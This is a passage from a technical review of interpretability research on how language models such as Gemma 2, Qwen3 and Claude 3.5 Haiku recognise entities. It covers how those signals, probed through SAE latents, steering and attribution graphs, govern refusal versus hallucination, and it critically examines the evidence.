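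They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with SAEs that had some of their weights kept at or near their random starting values. The table gives the JumpReLU results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Single-latent probing measures how accurately the best latent classifies texts, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

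| Test | Fully trained | Decoder fixed at random | Decoder kept near random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Another type of SAE was tested on how well a language model could describe what activates each latent. It scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with its decoder kept near random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful directions. They attribute the good probing results partly to dictionary size, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. They present this as a criticism of the tests and not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

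The baselines are only partly random. The encoder determines whether a latent fires, and training could still adjust it in both versions with a random decoder, so it isn't surprising that probing performance hardly fell. The "near random" decoder could also move quite far. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. Across the models and layers, fully trained SAEs did better than the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE reached 0.81 on probing, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for these three baselines.

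For the entity latents, the most relevant comparison is an SAE with a fixed random encoder, because separation scores depend only on when a latent fires. If the minimum rule found an almost equally good latent in such an SAE, the scores would be evidence that Gemma's activations differ between known and unknown entities, but not that the original SAE had isolated the model's own signal for the difference. Ferrando and colleagues compare their latents with randomly chosen ones when they steer the model. This is a weaker control for the search, which picks the best of several hundred thousand latents and so should be compared with the best of as many latents from a random encoder.

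## Steering Gemma 2 between refusal and hallucination

The two entity latents separate names Gemma 2 recognizes from names it doesn't. To test whether they also affect its answers, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 with each latent and counted how often it declined to answer. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the 2B model refuse almost every question. But the amount added was far larger than the latent's ordinary variation, so it is less clear that the model relies on this latent when it refuses without steering. The evidence that steering also causes hallucination is weaker and depends partly on single examples.

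### Counting refusals

The researchers turned their sentence-completion prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" For each of the four entity types, they asked 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of common ones, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They added each latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

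Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some questions of all four types. Adding the unknown-entity latent brought refusals close to 100% for every type, and adding the known-entity latent lowered them slightly. Projecting the unknown-entity direction out of the model's weights lowered refusals a lot. As a baseline, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. This baseline doesn't cover the weight edit, which would need a comparison with random directions projected out.

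The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker. Llama already refused a large share of questions about unknown entities, so the researchers tested it on known entities too. Adding its unknown-entity latent increased refusals, and projecting that direction out reduced them, but adding its known-entity latent did not reduce them.

Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions in Gemma 2 2B, using the smallest push in the original range. They had a language model label each reply by its content:

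| Entity type | Refusals without steering | Refusals with unknown-entity latent added |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 35% | 78% |
| Movies | 30% | 82% |
| Players | 33% | 80% |
| Songs | 34% | 76% |
| All | 33% | 79% |

The same steered replies had a refusal rate of 92% when scored by phrase matching. Some replies evidently contained a refusal phrase without declining to answer, for example because they then gave one. "Close to 100%" therefore overstates how often the model withheld an answer, but an increase of 46 percentage points is still large.

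Steering also left the mix of refusals almost unchanged. Expressions of uncertainty made up 39% of refusals before steering and 37% after, and rejections of the entity or the question's premise made up 33% both times. Steering seems to make the model's ordinary refusals more common rather than forcing one stock sentence.

### A push of twice the residual stream's length

Ferrando and colleagues chose α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector at the layers they steered. Suppose this vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the latent's direction d. Adding 2d gives a vector of length √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, which is only 27 degrees from d. Each later block rescales its input to a standard length, so it receives the original content at about 45% of its usual strength. Steering therefore adds a strong "unknown entity" signal and weakens everything else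 at that token, including the model's information about the entity, and either change could make the model refuse.

Che and Li compared the push with the latent's natural values. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's score before thresholding had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Steering with α = 400 raised the median to 117.8, almost four times that maximum. (The score rises by about 113 and not by 400 because the direction that the SAE uses to read the latent only partly overlaps with the direction that it uses to write it.)

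They then set the latent to fixed values at the last token of the entity's name, and nowhere else:

| Latent's value | Refusals on 400 questions |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top 5% of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as in the original steering | 49.0% |

The change at the natural value was 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so the latent has little or no effect there within its ordinary range. Che and Li set a separate direction for refusing on instruction to a natural value, and this raised refusals by 29 points, so this kind of test can detect an effect.

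The table also suggests that about three quarters of the original steering's effect depended on the tokens after the entity. Steering with the same extreme value raised refusals by 12 points when applied only at the entity token, and by 46 points when also applied to the tokens after it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool. The later tokens come just before the reply, so steering there could make the model start refusing without changing whether it recognizes the name.

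Che and Li also swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma refused questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often. The table shows how much of this gap appeared when they copied a value from an unknown entity into a question about a known one, and how much disappeared when they did the reverse. It also covers the mean-difference direction from layer 15 and a matching direction in Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was 44.75 points.

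| What they copied | Gap reproduced in known-entity questions | Gap removed from unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Mean-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Mean-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the latents is distinguishable from zero, although a test with 148 pairs of questions could have missed small effects. The mean-difference direction is the better candidate for something Gemma uses, since replacing its value at one token removed more than half of the gap. But it can't be the whole explanation, because copying its value into known-entity questions reproduced only 27% of the gap. When Che and Li disturbed an earlier layer and then restored the value along this direction, they reversed only 9% of the effect.

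Llama has the opposite pattern, possibly because its components are redundant. If several components carry the same signal, adding one may be enough to cause a refusal, while removing one changes little because the others remain. In Gemma, a refusal may need several components together, so removing one would have a large effect and adding one a small effect.

The small effect of removing the latent at one token is consistent with the large effect of the weight edit, because the edit removes the direction at every layer and token. When Che and Li tested the instruction-refusal direction, removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it everywhere lowered them by 45. The weight edit is therefore the best evidence that the model uses something along the unknown-entity direction, but it could also affect other signals that overlap with the direction, such as those that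 produce the wording of a refusal.

### What the evidence for hallucination consists of

In one example, Ferrando and colleagues induce a hallucination about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Without steering, the model declines to answer a question about him. When they add the known-entity latent, it invents an answer, as one would expect if the latent marks an entity as known.

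Beyond this example, the researchers report only how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly, so it can't have caused many new hallucinations on these questions. The weight edit lowered refusals much more. Most of the extra answers were probably false, because the questions were about entities whose attributes the model had failed to recall, but the researchers don't report how many were false.

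The reverse claim, that steering makes the model refuse questions about entities it knows, also has uneven support. For Gemma, the evidence is one example from each model size, both about a well-known basketball player. Refusals on known entities were counted only for Llama.

A second example shows how the reply changes with the size of the push. Leo Barnhorst is in the dataset as a basketball player, and Gemma 2 2B doesn't know him. The researchers asked where he was born and steered with increasing α, evidently using the unknown-entity latent:

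| α | Reply, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to personal details |
| 400 | No information about this player |
| 500 | "Leo Barnhorst, a professional soccer player" |
| 600 | Unable to give his birthplace |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1000 | Stray characters, then "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |
| 1100 | Links "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
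| 1200 | A garbled word, then a refusal |

At first the replies change as expected. A specific claim becomes vaguer and then turns into a refusal, which happens at only half the smallest coefficient used in the main test. But at a coefficient of 500, within the range that the researchers selected, the model gives Barnhorst the wrong sport, so steering meant to signal an unknown entity can also produce an invented detail. By 800, the text is breaking down. One question isn't enough to tell how often any of this happens, but the result suggests that the latent controls refusal only over a limited range.

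### Attention to the entity's name

The latents might also affect whether the model can retrieve facts about an entity. To trace how Gemma recalls facts, Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. They found that later attention heads move attributes from the name's last token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

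Two of these later heads, L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3, matter for all four entity types in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 raises the scores of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and L20H3 raises "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both raise "reggae" and "Jamaican".

How much an attention head attends to a token depends on a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the token it might read. An entity name's key comes from the residual stream at the name, so a latent there could change how strongly later heads attend to the name. Without steering, L18H5 and L20H3 attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent at the last token of a known name reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the known-entity latent increased it.

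The researchers checked this against ten random latents, using 100 prompts and averaging over all the heads in later layers. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the entity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
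| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The clear failure is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked latent succeeded in 9 of 10 comparisons, which is somewhat reassuring, but testing several latents makes it more likely that one will succeed.

The attention tests used a smaller steering coefficient than the refusal experiment, with α = 100 in the Gemma models. By Che and Li's measurements, this would raise the unknown-entity latent's score in Gemma 2 2B by about 28, close to the largest natural value they observed. The added vector is still about three times as long as the one the SAE would produce for that value. Even so, the attention results are less likely than the refusal results to depend on extreme activations.

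The unknown-entity latent may cause refusals by reducing attention to the name, so that the model retrieves no attributes, but Ferrando and colleagues don't test the whole chain. This route probably explains only part of the steering effect, because it depends on the entity token, where even extreme steering raised refusals by only 12 points in Che and Li's experiment. A direct test would hold the attention weights fixed while steering, as the sentiment researchers did in their punctuation experiment, and measure how much of the increase in refusals remained.

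### Asking the model whether it knows

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other entities and entity types. They measured the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Before steering, the difference was positive even for unknown entities, so the model leaned towards claiming knowledge it didn't have.

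Adding the unknown-entity latent lowered the difference for known entities, and adding the known-entity latent slightly raised it for unknown ones. The researchers compared both with a random latent and found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. The test doesn't depend on refusal phrases, so it is useful evidence that the latents affect more than the wording of refusals. But the unknown-entity latent may make the model more likely to answer "No" in general. Steering on unrelated yes-or-no questions would help distinguish these explanations.

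### Reuse by fine-tuning

The latents came from the base model, but the model learns knowledge refusal mainly in later training. Steering along the latents' directions still had a large effect on refusals after that training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that it connected refusal to a recognition signal the base model already had. If the later training had instead built a new detector for unknown entities along a different direction, steering along the old one should have had little effect.

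This account is plausible, and it resembles what happened with valence in OLMo-2-32B, where the base model already had the direction and later training made it influence choices. But the size of the push weakens the inference. The chat model may respond to an extreme value along the old direction even if it uses another signal for ordinary refusals, which would be consistent with the near-zero effect at natural values. The weight edit is stronger evidence because it doesn't require an extreme push. Steering successive training checkpoints at natural values would test the account more directly.

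### Different directions and the same opening word

Earlier work found that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked whether one direction could likewise make a model refuse for lack of knowledge instead of answering falsely. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and 784 factual questions, many about events after the model's training data ended.

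Kazei found three candidate directions, one from a linear probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, one from an SAE latent, and one from optimizing a vector to make refusal openings more likely. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees, much larger than those between the sentiment directions in GPT-2 small. Yet steering along any of them made the model begin most of its replies with words typical of its refusals, especially "As", from phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

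Kazei steered the model only once per reply, at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply began. The table shows the results of steering with the probe direction on 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, alongside the results of forcing the first word of the reply without changing any activations.

| Intervention | Replies with a refusal opening | Completed refusals |
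|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Push of 0.3 times the residual stream's length | 50% | 13% |
| Push of 0.9 times | 97% | 30% |
| Push of 1.8 times | 100% | 30% |
| First word forced to "As" | – | 37% |
| First word forced to "No" | – | 27% |

After the larger pushes, nearly all the replies began like refusals, but only about one in three ended as refusals. For example, the unsteered model wrongly named Luis Llosa as the director of *Emilia Pérez*, and after the push it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. Forcing "As" had about the same effect as the push. The refusal rates, 27% and 37%, differ by only three of 30 replies. A sample this small can't prove that the rates are equal, but the result fits Kazei's view that the directions select the first word and ordinary text prediction produces the rest of the reply.

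Very different directions can have the same effect because the first word changes once the push has a large enough component towards the vectors for refusal openings, whatever else it contains. The cosine between the probe direction and the SAE latent is about 0.25, so a probe push of 0.9 times the residual stream's length also pushes about 0.23 times that length along the latent. On a larger set of 201 questions, pushing along the latent alone produced refusal openings in 64% of replies at 0.21 times the length and 91% at 0.30 times. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the chosen direction is the one the model uses, or that there is only one.

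The objection applies less fully to Gemma. The original count required a typical refusal phrase, not just an opening word, and Che and Li's labels covered the content of each reply. Kazei's own Gemma 2 2B results, from a refusal direction at layer 19, also differ from those in Qwen:

| Push, relative to the residual stream's length | Completed refusals on 30 wrongly answered questions |
|---|---|
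| None | 0% |
| 0.31 times | 30% |
| 0.92 times | 40% |
| About 6 times | 87% |
| About 12 times | 67% |
| About 25 times | 57% |

Two random directions produced refusals in between 3% and 20% of replies at the two smallest push sizes, so the refusal direction has a specific effect at moderate sizes. With a push about six times the residual stream's length, 87% of replies were completed refusals, compared with one in three in Qwen. But a push of the same size in the opposite direction also produced refusals in 40% of replies, some of which began with garbled text. Very large pushes can evidently cause refusals just by disrupting the model. The entity study used a push of about twice the residual stream's length, which is between Kazei's moderate and extreme sizes, so the entity study's random-latent baseline is important. Kazei ran the forced-word test only in Qwen, so it is unclear how much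 of Gemma's refusal behaviour depends on the first word.

The two models may also refuse for different reasons. All 147 of Qwen's unsteered refusals were to questions about events after its training cutoff. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got at least two thirds of them wrong. A recent date seems to trigger refusal in Qwen, whereas an unfamiliar name can trigger it in Gemma. According to Kazei, Qwen answers by default, while Gemma refuses by default unless recognizing an entity suppresses the refusal. The evidence that Gemma 2 2B refuses by default is weak, because the unsteered model answered about two thirds of the questions about unknown entities, and adding the known-entity latent suppressed few of its refusals.

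### Detection and control in other models

Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting an unknown entity and controlling the response in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Steering with a direction that perfectly separated real entities from invented ones hardly changed refusals and could make fabrication worse. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the reply. A different direction controlled refusal well but detected unknown entities poorly. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20. The gap was present before the models' chat training.

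Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on held-out questions. The rotation raises its cosine with the refusal direction to roughly 0.4. Gemma's unknown-entity latent might likewise steer the model because it partly overlaps with a refusal direction. That would explain how it can have a strong effect at extreme values and almost none at natural ones. Measuring the angle between the two would be a simple first check.

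Attempts to reduce hallucination with such directions have had mixed results. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report that steering along directions from sparse projections can change how models respond when asked about unknown entities, with little disruption to their other behaviour. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. But according to Che and Li's summary of the results, steering with a single latent did not improve the model's calibration, and ablating several latents increased hallucination.

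## Known-entity features and a false citation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The steering experiments on Gemma 2 didn't show how recognizing a name leads to an answer or a refusal in ordinary use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a possible route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model at Anthropic. Their study is a useful check on the Gemma results because it used a different tool on a different company's model. It wasn't fully independent, because the team already knew of the Gemma study, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan commented on a draft.

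The tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, which are much like an SAE's latents, and its arrows show how strongly each node raises or lowers another. The features come from the 30-million-feature dictionary of a network that replaces the model's feed-forward blocks and approximates their outputs.

The substitute may not work the way the original model does, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) check the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by intervening on the original. The graphs keep the attention pattern fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

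### Refusal as the default

Michael Batkin is a made-up person. When the researchers gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a user turn which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the first word of the apology has two competing routes. In one, features related to sport push the model to name a sport. In the other, which has the stronger effect, a group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologize. These features are typically active in text where the assistant challenges a question's premise or says it lacks information. They get input from features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation, so the researchers conclude the "can't answer" features are on by default.

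A group of "unknown name" features also supports the refusal. They get input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model treats any name as unfamiliar until something suppresses these features.

When the prompt is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, called known-answer features below. Both the Jordan features and the known-answer features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

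In an attribution graph, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows, and the feature is active only if the sum passes a threshold. With invented numbers and a threshold of zero, the circuit might look like this:

input to "can't answer" = 3 + 2u − 6k

The 3 comes from the conversation format, u is the activity of the unknown-name features, and k is the activity of the known-answer features. A value of 1 is a strong natural activation.

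- For a stranger, u = 1 and k = 0, so the input is 5 and the model refuses.
- For a celebrity, u = 0 and k = 1, so the input is −3 and the "can't answer" features are off.
- For a name the model half recognizes, u = 0 and k = 0.4, so the input is only 0.6 and the model may answer.

The half-recognized name is the case that could produce a hallucination.

The evidence that refusal is the default comes from the arrows in a few graphs and the contrast with the plain-text prompt. A more direct test would measure the "can't answer" features over a large set of ordinary questions. The label "unknown name" is also tentative. Those features are consistently active on surnames, and the researchers named them for their place in the circuit rather than the text that activates them.

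### Interventions on the Batkin and Jordan prompts

The researchers finalized their feature groups and labels, then changed each group's activation in the original model. The table gives the strength of each change, as a multiple of natural activation, and the probabilities for the first word of the reply.

| Prompt | Intervention | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal 99.7%, "Chess" 0.01% |
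| Batkin | Known-answer features, +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" features, −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features, −20× | "Chess" 88%, refusal about 1% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known-answer features, −20× | Openings of words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" features, +20× | Refusal 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
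| Jordan | Unknown-name features, +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin prompt made the model fabricate an answer about which sport Batkin plays. Raising the known-answer features changed the logit difference between "Chess" and a refusal by roughly 11, a very large shift. "Chess" was already the most likely sport before any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%, so the interventions seem to have removed the refusal and exposed an existing guess. This fits the two competing routes in the graph.

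For Jordan, raising the "can't answer" features produced a refusal slightly more than half the time. Inhibiting the known-answer features stopped the model from saying "Basketball", but it then expressed a strange kind of uncertainty instead of giving an ordinary refusal.

Raising the unknown-name features didn't make the model refuse. The model still output "Basketball" 99% of the time, the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their reference level, and stronger steering broke the model before it refused. The invented formula predicts a refusal, because with u = 20 and k = 1 the input would be 3 + 40 − 6 = 37, more than seven times the input for a stranger. A sum with the same weights for every prompt therefore can't describe what Haiku does.

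One possible reason is that an arrow's strength depends on the attention pattern, which differs between prompts. The heads that carry the "unknown name" signal to the end of the Batkin prompt may not do so in the Jordan prompt. Another possible reason is that the features respond to surnames in general and are mislabeled. They do have some influence on the Batkin prompt, where inhibiting them lowered the "can't answer" features to 7%.

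The size of the interventions is a problem even for the expected results. Lindsey and colleagues report that they needed strengths "quite high relative to the feature activations on the original prompts", and they infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. The negative multiples are especially unnatural because these features never fall below zero in normal use. In the formula, switching off the unknown-name features for a stranger lowers the input from 5 to 3, which leaves the default refusal in place. Setting them to −20 lowers the input to −37, which would outweigh almost any other input. Such a test can show that a connection exists and whether it raises or lowers its target, but not how much it normally contributes.

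### The paper that Karpathy did not write

The researchers then looked at a hallucination that Haiku produced without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, but the researchers wanted to know why the model guessed at all.

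For comparison, the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The graph resembled the Batkin graph. The conversation format and two features for unknown names supported the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active.

When the researchers raised those features to 5×, Haiku called Batson a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At 15×, it described him as an American author and invented a book on business ethics called "The Batson Principle". Haiku still partly refused at 5× even though the "can't answer" and unknown-name features had already fallen to 10% or less. Either other parts of the model can produce the same caution, or these features became active again later in the reply.

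On the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer features were weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognized the name, that this recognition suppressed the refusal, and that Haiku then had to produce some title. To test this, they inhibited the known-answer features. At −5×, the "can't answer" and unknown-name features rose to 32% and 63%, not necessarily in that order. At −10×, both rose further and Haiku declined to name a paper without more context.

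This explanation is reasonable, but the measurements don't fit it well. The known-answer features were at 28% of their Jordan level on the Batkin prompt, which the model refused to answer. None of the three groups was above 16% on the Karpathy prompt, which it did answer. If the percentages are on the same scale, the known-answer features were more active for the invented athlete than for the real researcher, so their activity can't explain why the model refused only the first prompt. Features specific to Karpathy may have suppressed the refusal directly, as the Jordan features partly did.

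The inhibition experiment doesn't settle this. In the formula, setting k to −10 adds 60 to the input of the "can't answer" features, even if the known-answer features were inactive beforehand. Setting the known-answer features to zero would be a better test, because it would remove only what they naturally contribute.

Haiku also seems to have stored a correct answer. In a longer version of its reply, it first called Karpathy a co-author of the ImageNet paper, then attributed that paper primarily to others, and then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. A circuit that only controls whether the model answers doesn't explain why it gave the wrong title first.

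Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that this kind of misfire can happen when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That does not fit the Karpathy case well, because Haiku knew his field and at least one of his papers. The case is still useful because researchers were able to turn a natural hallucination into a refusal by changing features they had found on another prompt. But a single example cannot show how many of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way.

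### Comparison with the Gemma 2 results

Lindsey and colleagues describe their known-answer features as similar to the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found, and present their results as corroboration. The two studies' findings agree most strongly that chat models contain signals for familiar entities, and that changing these signals can change whether the model answers. The Haiku study also provides clearer evidence of induced hallucination, because its probabilities show invented answers replacing a refusal, while the Gemma study mostly counted refusals. However, these probabilities cover only a handful of prompts, far fewer than the Gemma experiments.

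The main addition is an inhibitory circuit, which suggests how recognizing an entity could affect refusals. In Haiku's graphs, the conversation format promotes refusal and familiarity removes it. This is compatible with the proposal that chat training connected refusal to a recognition signal the base model already had, but it doesn't test that proposal because the researchers didn't follow the circuit through training.

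Steering Gemma 2 2B worked mainly through the unknown-entity latent, while steering Haiku worked better through the known-answer features. This may be partly because most of the effect in Gemma seems to have come from steering the tokens just before the reply. At those tokens, the unknown-entity latent may have acted more like Haiku's "can't answer" features than like its unknown-name features.

Ferrando and colleagues searched for a single best latent, while Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, using the text that activated them and their connections in the graph. A group is less likely than a single latent to miss part of a signal that the dictionary has split among several entries. But grouping by hand requires more judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues did it on individual prompts, without thousands of labelled entities to measure how well each group detects familiarity.

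The graphs keep the attention pattern fixed, so they can't show whether familiarity also changes attention to the entity's name, as it seems to in Gemma. Both accounts could be correct, since familiarity could suppress refusal and also help the model retrieve facts.

A later experiment succeeded where the Jordan intervention failed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way lowered the rate for real but little-known ones from 81% to zero. Four automatic checks found no sign of broken text. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" may weaken the "known" signal as well as strengthen the "unknown" one. In Haiku, by contrast, raising the unknown-name features left the known-answer features at 106% of their usual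 level, so they could still suppress the refusal.

Without steering, Gemma-4-12B refused to discuss only seven of the well-known athletes, mostly those with lower familiarity scores. The scores separated refused from answered athletes with an AUROC of 0.955. This supports the idea that suppression depends on the degree of familiarity, although seven refusals is a small sample.

### Whether other models refuse by default

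The default may depend on how a developer trains its chat model. Kazei tested three small models on questions about events after their training data ended. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% (475 of 487), Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. The models had almost the same overall accuracy, 30–32%, so differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap.

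Kazei classifies Llama, like Haiku, as a model that refuses by default, and Qwen as one that answers by default. An SAE search in Qwen found latents for refusal but no comparable latent for false answers, as expected if Qwen answers unless something stops it. The search could have missed such a latent, because it used one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary reconstructed only about half of the variation in the activations.

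Training is a plausible explanation. Meta looked for questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly, then trained it to refuse them. Kazei found no equivalent step in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. But a high refusal rate doesn't show which circuit produces the refusals. Llama could refuse because a refusal default stays on, as in Haiku, or because it detects a recent date and switches refusal on. Questions about obscure people that mention no date would help distinguish these explanations.

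## Recognizing a name and knowing the answer

The entity latents in Gemma 2 respond to names, but a question asks for a fact about the thing named, and a hallucination is a false answer. A direction that predicts hallucination could therefore track familiarity (the model recognizes the name), possession (the model has stored the fact) or correctness (the answer it gives is true). These usually go together, but some questions separate them:

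| Question and answer | Familiar name | Fact stored | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when a famous journal was founded, the model makes up a plausible year | Yes | No | No |
| Asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answers "Chicago", although it gets the question right in another wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asked which country an obscure Katarzyna Nowak comes from, the model guesses Poland | No | No | Yes |

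Questions about founding years seem to cause many errors of the first kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that name recognition rises faster with an entity's prominence than knowledge of dates does. Error rates reached 37–47% on founding years, compared with under 1% on capital cities, probably because any four-digit year looks plausible.

Models also often answer wrongly despite having stored the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates, and separately answered the two factual questions that settled each choice. One Claude configuration got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false citation for Andrej Karpathy may be similar, since the model could also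 name a paper he did co-author.

Lucky guesses are a known problem for datasets. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because models can often guess the answer from a person's name.

The labels in the Gemma study don't fully separate whether the model has stored a fact from whether it answers correctly either. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's weights.

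Recognizing that a name is unfamiliar also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (about 0.99) even in the smallest of Brzezinka's Polish models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models almost never declined to answer questions about invented people.

### A latent for uncertainty in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used chat models and dropped every question that the model refused to answer. They recorded activations just before the answer, at the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn, because the model has read the whole question by then.

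The separation score from their first search counts only whether a latent fires. To take account of how strongly it fires, they ranked latents by a t-statistic:

t = (mean before right answers − mean before wrong answers) / √(variance_right/n_right + variance_wrong/n_wrong)

Suppose a latent averages 2 before right answers and 3 before wrong ones, with a variance of 4 and 200 answers in each group. The denominator is √(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.2, so t is −5, a clear difference. A latent for uncertainty has a negative t under this formula, so a search for one has to reverse the sign. If the latent fired on every question, its separation score would still be zero. As before, the researchers ranked latents by their worst result across entity types.

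Their main result comes from layer 13 of Gemma 2B IT, an 18-layer chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, because Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On held-out questions, the best latent reached an AUROC of 0.732 (reported as 73.2), so it was more active before the wrong answer than before the right one in about 73% of random pairs.

AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but a working detector does. With a cut-off chosen on separate validation data, the latent had an F1 score of 72. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the detector flags):

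F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 72 is a modest result. If half the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would score 67, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

These results cover movies, cities and songs. The researchers left out basketball players because Gemma 2B refused to answer almost all questions about them, which left few right or wrong answers to compare.

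On ordinary text, the latent activates where information is missing, as in passages about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a game whose platforms are still to be announced. "Unknown" is therefore a reasonable name for it. But it may predict errors partly because it responds to unfamiliar entities, on which the model makes many of its errors. Kazei found that probes for correctness barely beat simple features of the prompt in some models, so it would be useful to compare this latent with such features. The researchers report no steering experiments with this latent, so the evidence is only correlational.

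### Detecting invented entities in long answers

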